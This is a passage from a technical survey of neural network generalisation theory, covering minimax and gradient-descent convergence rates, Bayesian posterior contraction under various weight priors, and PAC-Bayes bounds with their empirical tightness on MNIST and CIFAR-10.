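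The table compares these assumptions for d = 10 and β = 2, ignoring logarithms.

| Target function | Minimax rate | Data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of smoothness 2 | n^(−2/7) | 11.3 times |
| Spectral Barron function | n^(−7/12) | 3.3 times |
| Composition of two-variable functions | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| Sum of one-variable functions | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times |

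Bayesian versions of these results, which put a probability distribution on the weights, follow in the next section.

### When training does not find the minimum, or goes too far

The theorems so far hold for networks at or near the lowest training loss in their class. Suh and Cheng call this a strong assumption, because the loss is not a convex function of the weights and gradient methods may not reach its lowest value. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem relates the excess risk to Δ, the expected difference between the training loss reached and the lowest one in the class. If Δ is larger than φ_n L log² n, the excess risk lies between two constant multiples of Δ. He leaves open how fast Δ falls with n for stochastic gradient descent.

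Networks used in practice also differ from those in the theorems. Because s or WL log N grows more slowly than n, the networks in the theorems cannot fit the noise in a large sample, and their training loss stays near the noise level. The image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained had dozens of parameters per example and fitted even random labels perfectly. Schmidt-Hieber writes that overfitted networks do not generalise well when the data are noisy, and that some form of regularisation or sparsity is essential.

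Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) show in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well* that excess risk can fail to approach zero as the sample grows, even when the target is smooth. They combine a very large number of small sigmoid networks and train all the weights by gradient descent. With high probability, the training loss comes within 1/(n log n) of the lowest value that any function could reach. They prove that every method that fits the training data this closely does badly on some distribution. For their network, the excess risk on that distribution is at least 1/6 for all large n, although the target is the constant zero function.

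The distribution puts all inputs on a finite set of points, and the outputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability. With n equally likely points, for example, about 37% of them appear exactly once in a sample of size n. The network reproduces the single observed output at each of these points, so its squared error from the true mean of 0 is 1, and these points alone give an excess risk of about 0.37. More data do not help if the number of points grows with n. The minimax rate holds for such distributions, so a method that avoids fitting the noise would succeed on them.

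This is a worst-case result. Kohler and Krzyżak note that it does not contradict the 2018 finding by Mikhail Belkin, Alexander Rakhlin and Alexandre Tsybakov that some interpolating methods reach optimal rates. The 2018 paper assumes that the inputs have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. A predictor can then fit each noisy output with a narrow spike, and new inputs rarely fall on a spike. When the inputs are drawn from a finite set of points, new inputs fall exactly on those points, where the spikes are.

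### Rates for overparameterised networks trained by gradient descent

Later results show that a heavily overparameterised network can avoid this failure if training starts from moderate weights and stops early. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, again combines many small sigmoid networks and trains all the weights. For any ε > 0, he proves an excess risk of order

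n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε)

for targets of smoothness β of at least 1/2.

In the 2019 settings, the initial weights ranged up to n⁴ and the step sizes added up to 2n². Kohler instead starts the input weights within a range of order n^(1/(2β+d)) log n, keeps the other inner weights within a fixed range, and sets the output weights to zero. His step sizes add up to less than a constant divided by n.

The weights therefore stay bounded throughout training. A sigmoid network with bounded weights has bounded derivatives, and functions with bounded derivatives have a limited covering number, however many small networks the sum contains. This limit prevents overfitting. The network still fits the target because, among so many random small networks, some are almost certainly close to useful ones. They need only small output weights, so a good solution lies close to the starting point. Near that point the network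 is almost a linear function of its weights, and the training loss behaves like a convex function.

Kohler also notes that the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights and keeps the random inner weights fixed, so the proof doesn't depend on the network learning useful features of the inputs.

The theorem also requires enormous networks. Even for β = 1 and d = 1, the number of small networks has to grow faster than n^186, which is 10^372 for 100 examples. Kohler and Krzyżak acknowledge in *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) that the network size and the number of training steps make this estimate impossible to compute. They propose a version that chooses its step size from the data, prove that it achieves the same rate, and test it on simulated data with one input variable.

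Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, replace the separate small networks by one wide network. Before training, each unit after the first hidden layer keeps its connections to r randomly chosen units in the layer below, and loses the rest. The algorithm halves each step size until the loss falls by enough or the step reaches a minimum size, and it stops when the steps add up to about 1. This removes the ε from the exponent and leaves only logarithms:

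excess risk ≤ constant · (log n)^(4dL+3) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

For β = 2 and d = 10, the theorem needs a depth of at least 4, so the logarithm is raised to the power 163. Even with a constant of 1, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10^2100. The required width is smaller than before but still impractically large. For β = 1 and d = 1, it must grow faster than n^26.

The same network's error can also fall faster when the inputs lie close to a surface of lower dimension d*, as images might. The rate then contains d* instead of d, provided the distance from the surface shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/(2β+d*)). With d* = 3 and β = 2, halving the excess risk takes about 3.4 times as much data, whatever the value of d.

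In simulations with one input and 100 to 400 examples, Kohler and colleagues used a pruned network of width 2,000 with about 60,000 weights. They chose the range of the initial weights and the stopping time on a held-out fifth of the data. At the higher of two noise levels, the network's median excess risk over 50 samples was 0.0086 for 100 examples and 0.0035 for 400. An ordinary network with three hidden layers had 0.0136 and 0.0037, and a smoothing spline, a standard method for one input, had 0.0076 and 0.0033. When they varied the total step size for 100 examples, the error was lowest at 0.5 and higher at 0.1 and 1, so the length of training controls how closely the network follows the data. The simulations show that the method works on this problem, but they do not test the theorem, which requires much larger networks and excludes target functions with a jump, like the one used here.

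*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, extends Kohler's rate to observations that depend on one another, if the dependence fades exponentially with the time between them. Daily weather might satisfy this condition.

None of these gradient-descent results covers targets composed of functions of few variables, for which networks have their clearest advantage over other methods. Kohler calls this case an open problem. According to the 2026 paper on dependent data, nobody knows whether gradient descent can take advantage of this structure unless the network or the number of training steps grows exponentially with n.

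## What rates do Bayesian posteriors over network weights reach?

Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires a number of non-zero weights that depends on the smoothness of the target, which is usually unknown. A Bayesian method can learn this number from the data. Before seeing any examples, one chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights. The n examples then turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit them well.

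### The contraction rate

In regression with normally distributed noise of variance σ², the posterior density of a network with weights θ is proportional to

(prior density of θ) × exp( −Σ (y_i − f_θ(x_i))² / (2σ²) ).

Suppose σ = 1 and two networks have the same prior density, but one has a sum of squared errors that is lower by 10. Its posterior density is then e⁵, or about 148, times that of the other. Such differences grow with n, so the posterior should concentrate around the true function f₀.

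Banerjee, Castillo and Ghosal (2021), in *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models*, define a sequence ε_n as a contraction rate if the posterior probability of lying within M_n ε_n of the true function f₀ tends to 1, on average over samples, for every sequence M_n that grows to infinity, however slowly. The rate describes how fast the posterior concentrates around a fixed f₀ over repeated samples drawn from it, not anyone's beliefs. It does not guarantee that a region with 95% posterior probability contains f₀ in 95% of samples.

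For a target of smoothness β with d inputs, the best possible contraction rate is n^(−β/(2β+d)). This is a rate for distance, so its square, n^(−2β/(2β+d)), is Stone's rate for squared error. With β = 2 and d = 10, halving the distance takes 128 times as much data, while halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much.

### Three conditions

Most proofs of contraction check three conditions from work by Subhashis Ghosal, Aad van der Vaart and colleagues from 2000 on. The conditions involve a function class F_n that may grow with n, and a constant c.

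- Size: the functions in F_n within any distance ε > ε_n of f₀ have a covering number of at most e^(nε_n²) at a fixed fraction of ε.
- Prior mass: the prior probability of lying within ε_n of f₀ is at least e^(−c·nε_n²).
- Remainder: the prior probability of lying outside F_n is much smaller than e^(−(c+2)·nε_n²).

With noise variance 1, a function at distance Δ from f₀ has an expected log-likelihood nΔ²/2 lower than that of f₀. This gap is at most nε_n²/2 for functions within ε_n of f₀, so enough prior mass there guarantees them a minimum posterior weight. At distance Mε_n the gap is M²nε_n²/2, which makes the weight of those functions negligible once M is large. However, a distant function can fit the noise by chance. The size condition limits the opportunities for this, and the remainder condition makes the functions outside F_n too improbable to matter.

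The size condition limits the number of non-zero weights in the network to about nε_n², ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the same order as in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem (about 19,300 for β = 2, d = 10 and a million examples). The prior-mass condition requires that some network approximate f₀ to within about ε_n, and that the prior give enough probability to weights close to that network's. The remainder condition means that the prior rarely produces networks much larger than necessary.

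### Spike-and-slab priors

Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, proved the first result of this kind for deep ReLU networks. They used a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is either zero (the spike) or drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 (the slab). Given the number s of non-zero weights, all choices of their positions are equally likely.

The probability of getting all s positions right is one divided by the number of ways to choose s of W positions. Each non-zero weight must then fall within some small distance η of its target, which has a probability of about η. The negative logarithm of the prior mass near the approximating network is therefore at most about

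s ln(eW/s) + s ln(1/η).

These two terms, for positions and values, also make up the length of a compressed file of a sparse network. The total number of parameters W enters only through a logarithm. Deeper and wider networks need more precise weights because errors can grow from layer to layer, and ln(1/η) is of order log² n at the depth used here. Choosing s of order n^(d/(2β+d)) meets all three conditions, and the posterior contracts at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) log^δ n for any δ > 1. The theorem assumes that β is less than d and that the size of f₀ has a known bound.

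So far the width and s depend on β, so Polson and Ročková also put priors on both. The prior probability of s non-zero weights is proportional to e^(−λs) for a constant λ, and the prior on the width falls even faster. The negative log prior probability of the right width and the right s is at most of order nε_n², so not knowing the smoothness β does not slow the rate. With a million examples and d = 10, n^(d/(2β+d)) is 100,000 for β = 1 and 1,000 for β = 5, and the same prior works for both. The depth grows like log n and does not depend on β.

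Polson and Ročková also prove that this posterior does not overfit, meaning that the probability it assigns to networks with more units or non-zero weights than the optimal order tends to zero. The fully connected network can still be very large. For β = 2, d = 10 and a million examples, with all constants set to 1, W is about 27 million, although only about 19,300 weights are non-zero.

The exact zeros help because a smoother prior may not put enough mass near zero. Banerjee and colleagues describe this for a simpler problem, estimating a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from one noisy observation of each. With a Laplace prior, whose peak at zero is sharp but finite, the most probable list converges at nearly the best rate, but the posterior as a whole contracts more slowly.

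Polson and Ročková's theorem measures distance at the n training inputs, so it covers how well the posterior recovers f₀ at those inputs but not at new ones. Their only experiment trained two ordinary networks by stochastic gradient descent, so it did not test the prior.

### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so practitioners often use variational inference, which picks from a family of simpler distributions the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. In *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning*, Chérief-Abdellatif (2019) proved that this approximation need not slow the convergence rate. He also measured distance over new inputs, drawn uniformly, which let him bound the excess risk directly.

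His version starts from a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 and so gives the data less influence. Contraction of a tempered posterior requires only the prior-mass condition. The best q minimises

(α/(2σ²)) × (average sum of squared errors under q) + KL(q ‖ prior),

a trade-off between fit and complexity that also appears in the PAC-Bayes bounds of the next section. If q has the same spike-and-slab form as the prior, its expected squared distance from f₀ is at most

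(2/(1−α)) · A² + (2/(1−α)) · (1 + σ²/α) · r,

where A is the distance from f₀ to the nearest network in the class, and

r = (s/n) · ( L ln(BD) + 2 ln(BLD) + ln(7dL · max(n/s, 1)) ).

D is the width and B is the largest size allowed for a weight. The complexity term r is roughly proportional to sL/n and depends on the width only through logarithms.

Suppose f₀ is itself a network with L = 5, D = 500, ten inputs and 1,000 non-zero weights between −2 and 2. With a million examples, σ = 1 and α = 1/2, the bound is 0.77. Doubling the width increases W from about 760,000 to about 3 million but raises the bound only to 0.83. The bound has explicit constants, but even in this favourable case it is close to the noise variance of 1.

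Chérief-Abdellatif also bounds the effect of imperfect optimisation. If an algorithm stops at an objective value G above the minimum, the bound grows by 2σ²G/(α(1−α)n). In the example, a G of 10,000 adds 0.08. He notes that it is hard to prove that any algorithm makes G small, because the objective is not convex. One can also learn the architecture by minimising the objective for each candidate and adding a penalty for its prior probability. The selected architecture achieves, up to constants, the best rate among the candidates, even when β is unknown.

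### Switching off whole nodes

Setting individual weights to zero saves memory but little computing time, because the weight matrices keep their dimensions. Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2023), in *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks*, instead use priors that remove whole nodes. Each node is either off, with all its incoming weights zero, or on, with normally distributed incoming weights that share a random scale. They study two distributions for this scale, which correspond to the group lasso and the group horseshoe, two standard methods for shrinking groups of weights.

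In Jantre and colleagues' bound on the squared contraction rate, the complexity term is the sum over layers of the number of active nodes times the width of the layer below, divided by n. If 40 of a layer's 400 nodes are active and the layer below has 400 nodes, that layer adds about 16,000 to the sum instead of 160,000. The width enters this term proportionally, whereas it enters the bound for individual weights through a logarithm. The variational posterior reaches the usual rate for smooth targets, up to logarithmic factors, if a suitable approximating network with few nodes exists, which Jantre and colleagues assume but do not prove.

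Jantre and colleagues also tested the method on a small convolutional network, although their theorems cover only fully connected ones. On MNIST, the group-horseshoe version kept 3.0% of the weights and needed 12.6% of the arithmetic operations. Its test accuracy was 98.98%, against 99.31% for an ordinary dense network. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell further, from 91.48% to 89.50%. The theory suggests a formula for the prior probability that a node is on, which contains an unspecified constant in an exponent. They set this constant to 10^(−9) because the probability can otherwise become so small that every node in a layer is removed.

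### Dense networks with Gaussian weights

The most common prior in practice gives every weight an independent standard normal distribution. The spike-and-slab theorems do not cover it, because it sets no weights to zero and so does not favour sparse networks. Kong and Kim (2024) proved the first near-optimal rate for this prior in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*.

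The obstacle was the size of the weights. Kohler and Langer had shown that dense networks can approximate smooth functions without sparsity, but their construction uses weights that grow with the required accuracy, and a normal prior makes large weights extremely improbable. At a weight of 100, the negative log density is about 5,000 for a standard normal prior but about 10 for a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails. Kong and Kim found a dense construction of similar size whose weights stay below a fixed limit. Each weight then lowers the prior density by at most a constant factor, so the prior-mass condition holds.

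The posterior contracts at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) log^γ n for any γ > 2. For compositions of functions of few variables, the rate depends on how many variables each step uses, not on d. Kong and Kim measure the distance over new inputs and use the ordinary posterior.

In this theorem, the complexity cost grows in proportion to W, because every weight has to be close to its target. The width must therefore be of order n^(d/(2(2β+d))), which keeps W below n for large n. The right width depends on β, so adapting to unknown smoothness requires a prior on the width.

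### Heavy-tailed weights in overparameterised networks

Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, remove both restrictions. They fix a network of width √n and depth slightly above log n, so W is larger than n. Every weight is non-zero and has the form σ_n ζ, where ζ comes from a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, and the scale

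σ_n = exp( −(log n)^(2(1+δ)) ), for some δ > 0,

shrinks faster than any power of n.

The tiny scale makes almost all weights negligible without setting them to zero, and the heavy tail allows a few to be large. With a million examples and δ close to zero, σ_n is about 10^(−83). A Cauchy weight with this scale exceeds 1 in size with a probability of the same order, so each large weight lowers the logarithm of the prior mass by about 191. A large normal weight would lower it by about 10^165. The total reduction under the Cauchy prior is about s times a power of log n, where s is now the number of weights that the approximating network needs. The other weights are small enough with high probability, so W affects the rate only through logarithms.

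The posterior reaches the rate φ_n of Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, up to logarithmic factors, and adapts to unknown smoothness and compositional structure without a prior on the width or on s. This holds for any width that is at least √n and grows like a power of n. If the width grows more slowly than √n, networks of that width cannot approximate some sufficiently rough targets at the required rate.

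Castillo and Egels mostly use the tempered posterior for a technical reason. Their prior gives probability to networks with many large weights, which makes it hard to find a class of networks that is both small enough for the size condition and probable enough for the remainder condition. They also prove a result for the ordinary posterior, but it requires a particular prior on the noise variance that depends on n. They conjecture that the rate holds without this choice of prior.

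In experiments they cite, networks with normal priors predicted better with a power above 1, the opposite of tempering, but this effect tended to vanish with heavier-tailed priors. This is some evidence that heavy tails suit trained networks better, but their theorems cover no power above 1 and do not show which power up to 1 works best.

They also prove the same rate for a variational approximation that treats all weights as independent and fits a location and a scale for each. This result requires a distribution with finite variance, which excludes the Cauchy. *Leveraging tails for adaptation* (2026) extends similar prior-mass results from regression to density estimation by exponentiating the network's output and rescaling it to integrate to 1.

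A prior whose scale changes with n cannot describe a fixed state of knowledge. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) instead uses a single prior for all sample sizes, for dense networks with one hidden layer. The width is random, and the weight distributions given that width are bounded. The tempered posterior again adapts to the smoothness and contracts at nearly the optimal rate. Placing enough prior mass near good approximating networks suffices for this result, so heavy tails are not essential when the width is random.

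The table compares how W enters the theorems for β = 2, d = 10 and a million examples. The values of W are calculated with all constants in the theorems set to 1.

| Prior | Source | W | Effect of W on the complexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-slab on single weights | Polson and Ročková | about 27 million | logarithmic, multiplied by s |
| Spike-and-slab on nodes | Jantre and colleagues | chosen beforehand | counts the weights entering active nodes |
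| Independent normal weights | Kong and Kim | about 270,000 | proportional |
| Independent heavy-tailed weights | Castillo and Egels | about 13 million | logarithmic |

### Targets with low intrinsic dimension

A function may be much rougher in some directions than in others. If its smoothness in direction j is β_j, the best contraction rate is n^(−β̃/(2β̃+1)), where 1/β̃ is the sum of the 1/β_j. With equal smoothness β in all d directions, β̃ is β/d and the formula gives Stone's rate again. For a function of ten inputs with smoothness 2 in two directions and 20 in the other eight, β̃ is about 0.71. Halving the squared error then takes about 3.2 times as much data, compared with 11 times if the smoothness is 2 in every direction.

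Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* that sparse networks reach this rate, up to a factor of (log n)^(3/2), for targets that belong to Besov spaces or are compositions of functions from such spaces. Castillo and Egels had covered some of these targets with tempered posteriors under a stronger smoothness condition. Lee and colleagues use the ordinary posterior, which adapts to unknown smoothness through priors on the width and on s.

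Their slab can be a normal distribution, so the weights need no limit fixed in advance. They also replace the exact spike at zero with a very narrow continuous distribution. In one example, each weight comes from the narrow distribution with probability 1 − 1/W and from a wide one with probability 1/W, so the expected number of large weights under the prior is about one for the entire network. Evidence for any others must come from the data. The conditions exclude the widely used horseshoe prior, because it puts too little mass extremely close to zero and its tails are too heavy.

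### Sampling and approximation in practice

Apart from the variational results, these theorems describe posteriors that nobody can sample exactly for a large network. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard method, moves through the space of weights in small random steps and visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability. With a spike-and-slab prior, it must also search over the positions of the non-zero weights. A network with 27 million weights, 19,300 of them non-zero, has about 10^69,000 possible patterns. Heavy-tailed and normal priors on a fixed architecture avoid this search, but Castillo and Egels still expect sampling to become intractable for very large networks because the posterior has many separate peaks in a very high-dimensional space.

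Variational methods scale better, but treating the weights as independent can distort the uncertainty of the predictions. The rates for these methods also assume that optimisation comes close to the best approximation in the variational family, which nobody has proved for deep networks.

None of these theorems covers the ordinary posterior of an overparameterised network with independent standard normal priors on its weights. Kong and Kim's network has fewer weights than examples when n is large, and Castillo and Egels need heavy-tailed priors for larger networks.

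## How tight are PAC-Bayes bounds?

A PAC-Bayes bound, like a Bayesian method, uses a prior distribution over the weights and a second distribution chosen after seeing the data. Unlike a contraction rate, it assumes nothing about the target function and gives a numerical bound for the actual sample size. The bound applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights from the second distribution for every prediction. David McAllester proved bounds of this kind in the late 1990s, after related work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson.

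### The theorem and its proof

Let P be the prior, fixed before anyone sees the training data, and let Q be any other distribution over the weights. The training error and true error of Q are the averages of these errors over networks drawn from Q. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

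The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates where P has little probability. With n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the allowance is 2.0 percentage points for a KL divergence of zero and 22.5 points for 1,000. If Q puts all its probability on one function h, which has probability π(h) under P, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)), and the theorem reduces to the Occam bound apart from a small logarithmic term. Under a continuous prior, any single setting of the weights has probability zero, so Q has to spread over a region to keep the divergence finite.

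The proof has two steps. The change of measure holds for any function F of the weights:

average of F under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^F under P ).

This holds because F − ln(q/p) is the logarithm of e^F · p/q and, by Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. This step replaces Q, which depends on the data, with P, which does not.

The moment bound then controls the average under P. Let kl(a‖b) be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, and set F(w) to n times kl(training error of w ‖ true error of w). For fixed weights the training error is an average of independent losses, and Andreas Maurer showed in 2004 that e^F then averages at most 2√n over samples. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average under P exceeds 2√n/δ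 with probability at most δ. Because kl is convex, the two steps together give

kl( training error of Q ‖ true error of Q ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The square-root form follows from kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(a − b)². The kl form is tighter, especially at low error. If the training error is zero, it bounds the true error by the right-hand side, which shrinks like 1/n for a fixed KL divergence.

Researchers call Q the "posterior", but it doesn't have to be related to the prior by Bayes' rule or any similar formula. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, point out that there is therefore no "true" PAC-Bayes posterior for Q to approximate. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, however, the Bayesian posterior minimises the sum of the total training loss and the KL divergence. The minimum equals minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood,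 which is the average likelihood of the training data under the prior. According to *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Pascal Germain and colleagues used this link in 2016 to derive bounds that tighten as the marginal likelihood rises.

### Flat regions and the number of parameters

Suppose that P and Q are normal distributions with the same variance σ² for every weight, P centred at w₀ and Q at the trained weights w. The divergence is then

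KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

If training moved the weights a distance of 10 and σ is 0.1, the KL term is 5,000, and the bound allows a generalisation gap of 21 percentage points at n = 55,000. With σ = 0.05, the KL term is 20,000 and the allowed gap doubles to 43 points.

The largest usable σ depends on how much noise can be added to the weights before the training error rises. Near a minimum of the loss, noise of variance σ² raises the average training loss by about σ²/2 times T, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. If we allow a rise of ρ, the divergence becomes T‖w − w₀‖²/(4ρ). In a flat region T is small, so σ can be large and the bound is tighter. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar argument in 1997 in terms of description length.

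The number of parameters W does not appear in this formula, but it can still matter. If every weight moves by a similar amount, the squared distance is proportional to W, and noise in many weights adds up, which may force σ down. The effect of W is much stronger if the prior is wider than the noise that the network tolerates. With standard deviations σ₀ for P and σ for Q,

KL(Q‖P) = W · ( ln(σ₀/σ) − ½(1 − σ²/σ₀²) ) + ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ₀²).

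For σ₀ = 1 and σ = 0.048, each weight adds about 2.5 to the KL divergence. With these values, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports bounds on MNIST of 153% for a network with 110,578 weights and 947% for one with 4.2 million. The bounds therefore grew like √W, as parameter-counting bounds do.

Two choices remove most of the divergence between Q and the prior. First, the prior's variance can match the noise. The theorem allows choosing this variance after training from a grid of values fixed beforehand, which adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound. Second, Q can have a separate variance for each weight. A weight whose value barely affects the predictions can then keep the prior's mean and variance, so the divergence comes only from weights that the data determine more precisely than the prior did.

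### The first informative bounds for large networks

John Langford and Rich Caruana applied a PAC-Bayes bound to networks with two hidden units in 2001. They measured how far each weight could move without raising the training error much. This method does not work for large networks because most single weights have a negligible effect. Dziugaite and Roy instead minimised the bound itself by gradient descent in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017).

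They trained fully connected ReLU networks with SGD to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images, reaching almost zero training error. They then centred Q at the trained weights, gave each weight its own variance, and centred P at the random initial weights. Over 200,000 steps, they adjusted the centre and variances of Q and the variance of P to minimise the sum of a smooth training loss and the square-root term. They computed the final bound from the kl form, with a failure probability of 3.5%. The table gives errors and bounds in percent.

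| Hidden layers | W | Test error, SGD network | Test error, randomised network | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5,144 | 16.1 |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5,977 | 17.9 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5,791 | 17.0 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6,534 | 18.6 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8,558 | 22.3 |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7,861 | 20.1 |
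| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 201,131 | 135.2 |

All the bounds for true labels are well below the 50% error of guessing, although the networks have 6 to 43 parameters per image. The best upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million. The PAC-Bayes bounds are still about five to six times the test error of the randomised network, and a bound computed from held-out images was about 3%.

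Part of this success comes from the kl form, which gives 16.1% in the first row, where the square-root form would give about 24.5%. The dependence on W is also mild. From the network with two hidden layers of 300 units each to the one with two of 1,200, W grows by a factor of 7.3 and the divergence by a factor of 1.5, or roughly like W^0.2. The bound still rises with W, even though the test error does not.

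With random labels, the SGD network reached a training error of 0.7%, and the optimised bound was vacuous. The optimisation stopped at a Q with a training error of 11% and a very large divergence from the prior. Any valid bound must be at least 50% here. Returning Q to the prior would have been best, giving a training error near 50%, a divergence near zero and a bound just above 50%.

Dziugaite and Roy read the results for true labels as evidence that SGD finds weights surrounded by a large region of nearly equally good ones. In those runs, the SGD weights stayed closer to the centre of Q than a typical draw from Q does. With random labels, the centre moved far from the SGD weights. They also computed a path-norm bound for a network with 600 hidden units. It became vacuous within the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen appreciably below that of guessing.

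### Priors learned from part of the data

The KL divergence is large mainly because the prior is centred at random weights, far from any good network. The theorem allows a prior trained on some of the examples, provided that the training error in the bound comes from the others. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the centre of the prior on half of MNIST. They then trained Q on all 60,000 images and computed the bound on the half that the prior had not seen. They also changed the training objective. Instead of the square-root form, they minimised a formula that is tighter whenever the true error is below 25%:

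( √(training error + K/2) + √(K/2) )², where K = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The table gives their results with this objective on all ten digits, in percent. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 600 units each, and the convolutional one has four layers.

| Network | Prior centred at | Bound | Test error, randomised network | Test error, centre of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
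| Fully connected | random weights | 31.6 | 9.2 | 87.9 |
| Fully connected | weights trained on half the data | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional | random weights | 21.7 | 5.1 | 94.8 |
| Convolutional | weights trained on half the data | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training gave test errors of 1.5% for the fully connected network and 0.9% for the convolutional one. With a random prior, minimising the bound produces a much worse network than ordinary training does, because the KL term pulls the weights back towards their random start. Giving the KL term less weight lowers the test error but loosens the bound. One such objective reached a test error of 2.9% on the fully connected network, with a bound of 55%.

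With a trained prior, the bound is within one percentage point of the test error. However, the randomised network is no more accurate than the centre of the prior, so training on the other 30,000 images brought no measurable improvement, and they served only as a test set. If a fixed network misclassified 1.04% of them, a standard binomial bound would limit its true error to about 1.2%, compared with 1.55% from PAC-Bayes. The binomial bound would also apply to a network without noise.

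*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) leaves trained priors out of its study. The researchers argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, using a trained prior amounts to a more complicated train-test split. A PAC-Bayes bound with a trained prior is worth the effort only if training on the data not used for the prior reduces the network's error by more than the KL term adds to the bound.

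The bound can also help choose settings without a separate validation set. In more than 600 runs by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on a tenth of MNIST, with different learning rates, dropout rates and prior variances, runs with smaller bounds tended to have lower test errors. Choosing among many settings loosens the bound only slightly, since a union bound over 42 million of them adds about 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the kl form.

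### Tighter bounds without a trained prior

García-Pérez and colleagues sought better bounds for priors centred at random weights. The kl form of the bound has no explicit solution for the true error, so earlier objectives minimised a looser closed-form bound. The new work showed how to differentiate the kl solution directly. It also rescaled the smooth loss during training so that it approximates the classification error, which the bound concerns.

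On MNIST, with a fully connected network of the same size, their best bound was 31.5%, almost exactly the 2020 figure. All three objectives they compared gave this bound once the weight of the KL term was tuned. Better formulas therefore seem to offer little further gain for this prior and this family of distributions.

On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained error bounds of 73.8% for a convolutional network with 9,946 parameters and 75.8% for one with 315,722, compared with a 90% error rate for random guessing. They describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained one by compression in 2022. The networks misclassified more than half of the training images. For larger networks, the optimisation left Q at the prior, and the bound was vacuous. García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty grows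 with the raw number of parameters, and that PAC-Bayes in its current form is unlikely to explain why deep learning works.

### Divergence that has no effect on the function

Part of the KL divergence comes from weight differences that don't affect the network's function. Rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor of 10, as in the path-norm example, changes no predictions but can raise the squared distance from the prior's centre almost a hundredfold. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) remove this excess by searching for the rescaling of the units that minimises the divergence.

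This is valid because the theorem holds for every Q at once. Rescaling the weights drawn from Q gives another distribution with the same predictions and therefore the same errors, so the bound can use its divergence even if the rescaling depends on the data. For a normal prior centred at zero, the divergence is a convex function of the logarithms of the rescaling factors, so it has a single minimum. The algorithm finds this minimum by adjusting one unit at a time, with an explicit formula for each step.

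Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The divergence typically fell by a factor of 4 and the bound by a factor of 2, as expected when the bound scales with the square root of the divergence. Some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

Reordering the hidden units also leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, and Dziugaite and Roy show that accounting for a set of such symmetries can lower the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number, which is about 3,200 for this layer. This would be a large reduction in a divergence of 5,144, but they know of no tractable way to achieve it. As a substitute, they centre the prior at the initial weights instead of zero, since SGD probably keeps most units in the order that the initialisation gave them.

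### A bound over functions

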